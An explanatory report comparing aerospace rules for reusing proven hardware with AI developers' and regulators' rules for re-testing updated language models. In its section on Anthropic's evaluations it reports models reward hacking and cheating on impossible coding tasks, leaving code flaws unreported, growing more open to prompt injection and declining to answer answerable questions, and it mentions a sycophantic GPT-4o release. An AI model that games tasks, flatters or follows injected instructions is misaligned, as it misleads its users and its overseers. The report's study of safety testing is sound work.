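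Such tests give model developers an option that the spacecraft programmes lacked. Once somebody finds a fault in a base model, developers can search a public repository for its descendants, including undeclared ones, and warn their users. They still have to test each descendant, and they can't search companies' private models.

Determining which model descends from which is harder. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) can show that two models are related, but not whether one is the parent of the other or both come from a third. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) uses further properties of the weights to work out which model is the parent and reconstruct a family tree.

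A more recent method, in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), assumes that no model is missing from the tree, which is unlikely on a public repository. If a developer fine-tunes a base model, fine-tunes the result again and then deletes the middle version, the final model may look like a direct child of the base. A fault that began in the deleted model would then seem to have started in the final model, and nobody would know to check the deleted model's other descendants.

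## How much re-testing a changed component or model needs

A developer can use a model's family tree to see which older test results might apply to it, but must then decide which results to rely on and which tests to rerun. Aerospace engineers, AI companies and lawmakers have all written rules for this, but they disagree about which changes should require new tests.

### Gates and scores for flight hardware

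Lewis and Speece set out six decision gates for a programme that wants to reuse a product:

| Gate | What engineers decide | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification certified | Whether the record of the old qualification is complete and valid | The record is inaccurate |
| Qualification completion | Whether filling gaps in the record is worth the time and money | Engineers lower their standards to fit the data they have |
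| Compatible | Whether the product meets the new programme's requirements | The requirements are still vague |
| Program baseline change | Whether the programme can relax its requirements to suit the product | The change upsets other parts of the system |
| Use without modification | Whether the unchanged product could qualify for the new requirements | It fails qualification |
| Modify product | Whether engineers can change the product to meet them | The modified product fails, or interacts badly with the rest of the system |

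A product that passes the compatibility gate can fly as it is, and the last three gates are the options for one that doesn't. For software, Lewis and Speece mainly use the gates for compatibility, changed requirements and modification.

They want an independent board involved because a programme that is short of money may be too willing to approve reuse. They also want engineers to define the certification requirements well before collecting the data, so that nobody drops a requirement because the evidence for it is missing. The programme records its reasons in a reuse plan and has to reopen the decision if its requirements or the product change.

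To compare the options, Speece (2010), in *Objective Criteria for Heritage Hardware Reuse*, adds a Heritage Readiness Level, a score from 1 to 9. A first assessment covers five questions:

1. Design: does the item need a design change?
2. Performance: are the new performance requirements stricter?
3. Manufacturing: will the manufacturer make it differently?
4. Environment: will it face harsher conditions?
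5. Program controls: does the new programme have stricter controls that make reuse less practical?

These questions help a programme narrow its options. Before a final decision, specialists score 177 parameters, from soldering to shock. Each parameter gets four marks, for the evidence from earlier use, how fully the new programme has defined its requirements, how well the item meets them, and how much work remains. An unknown scores 1, the same as a failure. The overall level can simply be the average.

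Speece's worked example is a propulsion valve that scores 6 on the five questions, 7 on a list of 20 parameters and 8 on all 177. The score of 6 hides a weakness in manufacturing, which got the lowest possible mark on three of the four measures. A 9 for clearly defined requirements raised manufacturing's average to 3, and good marks in other areas raised the valve's overall score.

Averaging is risky when a single fault can destroy a spacecraft. If 176 parameters score 9 and one scores 1, the average is

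$$\frac{176 \times 9 + 1}{177} \approx 8.95,$$

which rounds to 9. On Speece's scale, an item at that level needs nothing beyond acceptance testing. Ariane 501's inertial unit might have scored almost as well, with one very poor mark for the trajectory. Speece does expect specialists to follow up the weak entries, and a programme would be wise to read those before it looks at the average.

Speece recommends scoring an item early, while the programme can still choose another, and again as the design matures. If nobody repeats the assessment, engineers may not discover that the item needed modifying until it is in orbit. JPL drew a similar lesson from Mars Observer and recommended a new review after any major mission change.

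### Goddard's approach to inherited items

NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center used to insist that inherited items meet its current requirements. *Goddard Develops Risk-Based Approach to Using Inherited Components* describes why that stopped working. Over about seven years, the number of such items rose sharply, and some circuit boards had 100 or more modifications from the original design. Goddard asked manufacturers to change their methods, but the manufacturers sold the same product to many customers and had little reason to customise it. Goddard's engineers eventually decided that the request was a mistake, because altering a working product for NASA would make it an untried one.

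Goddard now assesses the risk of each item instead. According to *GSFC Risk Assessment Process for Inherited Items* (Lindsey, 2018), engineers collect the item's test results, flight history and failures, along with any changes to the factory, process, suppliers or company ownership. They compare the old conditions with the new ones, including the demands on the item, and ask the vendor about anything unclear. Then they rate the remaining risks by likelihood and consequence, and recommend which requirements the project can waive.

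The recommendations vary a good deal:

- Goddard's reviewers advised accepting some commercial reaction wheels as black boxes, without new qualification or checks on the vendor's processes. The wheels still had to pass full functional tests. In one case the reviewers also asked whether the wheels contained parts from a batch that was causing trouble elsewhere.
- Some spare circuit boards needed no new design review, but had to go through the previous mission's full test plan again.
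- Mirrors that a project planned to reshape needed new qualification.

Goddard therefore saves mostly on design reviews and paperwork, and keeps the tests that show whether an item works. The Genesis board was stricter and wanted all inherited hardware to get the same review as new designs. NASA says Goddard's policy is working smoothly, but gives no failure rates for the items accepted under it.

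A developer could accept an unchanged model as a black box in much the same way, provided they test it in the new product. Goddard's objection to altering a working product also applies to models. A developer who retrains a model to meet one more requirement loses some of the evidence that it meets the others.

### Anthropic's 2025 rule and Claude Opus 4.1

AI companies have mostly written their rules around dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), were in force when the company released Claude Opus 4.1, an update to Claude Opus 4, in August 2025.

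The policy required comprehensive safety evaluations for any model "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo them. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Opus 4.1, a model could meet this standard in two ways:

- Automated tests in risky subjects showed at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power.
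- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other work on drawing out the model's capabilities had accumulated.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, had used different numbers. It aimed to evaluate the company's models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Neither pair of numbers marks a known boundary between safe and unsafe changes.

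Anthropic's rule prevented a developer from avoiding new tests by releasing many small updates. Each model was compared with the last fully evaluated model, so gains accumulated across updates. Four updates that each raise effective compute by 50% multiply it by $1.5^4 \approx 5.1$, which is over the limit.

Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so the policy didn't require Anthropic to run new evaluations. Anthropic ran automated ones voluntarily, but left out trials with human participants and didn't ask its government partners to test the model before release. Most results were close to those of Opus 4. Opus 4.1 cooperated with seriously harmful requests about 25% less often, but it did slightly worse on some tests of reward hacking, in which a model finds a loophole instead of doing the task properly. On one set of coding problems, its rate of reward hacking rose from 9% to 12%. Anthropic thought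 the model might be somewhat more likely to cheat in real use, and the two conditions could not have detected that change.

The new tests also revealed an error in an earlier result. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4 cheated on 5% of impossible coding tasks when told not to cheat, but the correct figure was 19%. Opus 4.1 cheated on 18%, a slight improvement that would have looked like a large increase in cheating without the correction.

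Speece's five questions give a different picture of the update:

| Question | Answer for Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|
| Did the design change? | Yes. The weights are different, though Anthropic built the model so that it would behave much like Opus 4 |
| Are the performance requirements stricter? | Slightly. Anthropic presented it as better at reasoning and following instructions |
| Did the developer make it differently? | Unknown. The addendum doesn't describe the training |
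| Will it face harsher conditions? | Probably not much harsher, since it updates a model already in use, though people may give a better model harder tasks |
| Are the controls stricter? | No. Anthropic used the same standard of safeguards as for Opus 4 |

Lewis and Speece would treat Opus 4.1 as a modified product because its design changed, and would test it as a new one. Anthropic's policy required no tests. The rules differ so much because Anthropic wanted to know whether the model had become more dangerous if misused, while Lewis and Speece want to know whether a product still works as intended.

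### The 2026 policy and Claude Opus 4.8

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which has a section on Risk Reports. These reports assess the risks from all the company's models together, and they remain in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a new model's risks if the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks the company has already analysed publicly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 states this standard without a numerical threshold.

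In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle and complains that the change broke promises many people had relied on. Researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, take a milder view in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They say that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice.

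Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and argued that it needed only automated tests for chemical and biological risks. The argument has four steps:

1. Anthropic had already tested a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, with its full set of evaluations. These included attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task.
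2. It concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.
3. Opus 4.8 is less capable overall.
4. Opus 4.8 therefore doesn't cross the threshold either.

This is a heritage argument in which the proven item is a stronger relative of the new model rather than its parent. It is sound if more capability never makes a model less dangerous and the new model is no better than the proven one at any skill that matters. A lower average score doesn't establish the second condition. Suppose the proven model scores 9 and 5 on two skills, and the new model scores 7 and 6. The new model has the lower average, but it would help more with a task that depended only on the second skill.

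Anthropic's results mostly fit the argument. Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 on the company's general capability index, and Mythos Preview scored 158.3. Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on one of nine life-science tests, tied on another and did worse on seven. But it did better on two of the tests specific to biological risk.

One test measured whether a model could get DNA designs past the screening that synthesis companies use. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic attributes the difference to its grading script, which it believes wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview.

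In the other test, the models ranked RNA sequences by how well they would perform a function. Opus 4.8 was slightly better across the whole set, with a correlation of 0.786 to Mythos Preview's 0.768. Anthropic replies that only the top of the ranking matters in practice, because those are the sequences somebody would develop. Among the top 5%, Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview scored 0.214. Both explanations may well be right, but Anthropic's earlier system cards didn't report the top 5% measure, and a new measure is more convincing when the developer chooses it before seeing the scores.

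Anthropic had also recently reworded the threshold. It used to cover models that could significantly help a team create such weapons, and now covers models that could replace scarce, world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification and believes its earlier arguments work under either wording. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the system card, thezvi calls the new threshold strictly harder to cross and says the change weakens the policy. Lewis and Speece worried about a similar risk, that engineers would lower a requirement when the evidence fell short, though thezvi doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 crossed the old threshold.

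Thezvi accepts that Opus 4.8 adds little to chemical and biological risk, but would have liked Anthropic to run the manual tests anyway, to keep up good habits. Thezvi also warns about "double counting", where a company judges a strong model too dangerous to release, then cites it as the reason a slightly weaker one needs no extra precautions. Thezvi doesn't think this happened with Opus 4.8, because Anthropic seems to have considered Mythos Preview acceptable except for its hacking skills. Still, comparing a new model with a stronger one can show that the new model is safe enough only if the stronger one was safe enough for the same use.

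The intended use was different. Anthropic made Opus 4.8 generally available, so it had to consider two risks that its assessment of Mythos Preview had left out: that the model might undermine research at other AI developers, and that it might undermine decisions in major governments. Anthropic judged that neither raised the overall risk significantly.

### Changes in behaviour that capability didn't predict

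Anthropic ran a new alignment assessment of Opus 4.8 rather than relying on Mythos Preview to show that the model was well behaved. Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on most measures. For example, it was much less likely to leave flaws in its code unreported.

But the new model was somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads. Thezvi compares rates of 0.26% for Opus 4.8 and 0.07% for Opus 4.7. The blogger suspects that Anthropic caused the increase by removing some training on dealing with adversaries, because that training had made Opus 4.7 less honest. Anthropic says its safeguards close the gap in practice, but thezvi was still worried about letting the model control a computer.

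In another test, the model reads a passage that clearly answers a question, and the correct answer matches a social stereotype. Accuracy fell from 81% for Opus 4.7 to 72% for Opus 4.8 because the newer model more often responded that it couldn't determine the answer. Opus 4.8 scored only 1.4 points higher than Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's capability index, so the index would not have revealed either change.

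Anthropic uses earlier models as evidence about how its current ones behave. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Two of the four supports for that claim are experience with previous models and the company's assessment of the current ones. The report also lists as a limitation that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

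The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered changes in how a model was used as well as changes to the model itself. It applied to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability level that OpenAI's existing safeguards didn't address. It could therefore apply to an unchanged model if, for example, OpenAI published its weights or let customers fine-tune it.

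That was closer to the aerospace idea of an operating envelope, but it still depended on dangerous capabilities. In the same month, OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. A rule about weapons or hacking capabilities would have given no reason to stop that release, because flattery isn't one of them. OpenAI later said behavioural problems such as deception could block a release.

### Legal and aviation rules

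In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties. The main indication is that the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. If the original developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, another company would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to cross the threshold. A fine-tune on 3 million tokens would use about one five-millionth of the original compute, yet a few dozen training steps can be enough to make a model misaligned. The threshold is therefore a poor guide to whether a model needs new tests, though it is a reasonable way to decide who should document the model, since few people would want every hobbyist who fine-tunes one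 to have a large company's duties.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new covered model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but the largest developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. GovAI notes that such frameworks were a foundation for SB 53, so on this question the law largely depends on the companies' own rules.

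Aviation guidance focuses more on the new use. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed that anyone reusing a trained model should first check whether its intended behaviour, operating conditions and performance match the new application. For a ready-made model, the applicant should also analyse any functions the application doesn't need and prepare to deactivate them.

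The Ariane 5 project would have benefited from that advice, since the rocket was lost through an alignment function it didn't need. But the advice is hard to follow for a language model, because its abilities can't be switched off like functions in flight software. Nobody can point to the weights that let a hospital's model write poetry, for example. The nearest equivalent is a tool by Qi and colleagues that removes irrelevant weights from image classifiers, but it left many inherited defects in place.

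### Choosing tests for each update

Triggers based on compute or capability are practical because developers can measure both, and outsiders can check whether a company followed a numerical rule. These triggers also suit the risk of misuse. If a model can't do much to help someone make a weapon, a slightly weaker model probably can't either, so repeating an expensive trial with human participants would add little.

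A model's disposition has no such ordering. A weaker model can be more deceptive or easier to manipulate than a stronger one, and an update that leaves capability unchanged can make either problem worse. A developer could therefore run expensive misuse trials only when a capability increase triggers them, and run behavioural tests on every update. Anthropic did roughly this for both Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8. But the policy didn't require any tests for Opus 4.1, and a company in a hurry can drop voluntary ones.

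The main objection to more testing is the time and work it takes. Opus 4.8 appeared only six weeks after Opus 4.7, and its system card is more than 240 pages long. Trials with human participants could hardly keep up with that schedule. Delay can also cause harm if the update fixes a safety problem, because people keep using the faulty version while the developer tests its replacement.

Suppose the current model causes $h$ serious failures a day, and testing the fix takes $D$ days. There is a probability $q$ that the fix has a new fault, which would cause $H$ failures before anyone noticed, and the tests would catch such a fault with probability $s$. Testing prevents more failures than it causes if

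$$q\,s\,H > h\,D.$$

In an invented example, $h$ is 10, $q$ is 5% and $H$ is 10,000. A full set of tests that takes two weeks and catches half of new faults prevents 250 failures on average, but the delay causes 140. A set of automated tests that takes one day and catches 40% of new faults prevents 200, and the delay causes 10. Although the quicker tests miss more faults, they prevent a net 190 failures, compared with 110 for the full set.

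A developer in this position could release the fix after the quick tests and continue with the slow ones. If the slow tests reveal a serious fault, the developer can restore the previous weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and the old test results will still apply to those weights. A developer that publishes its weights can't recall the copies, so it has a stronger reason to finish the slow tests before release.
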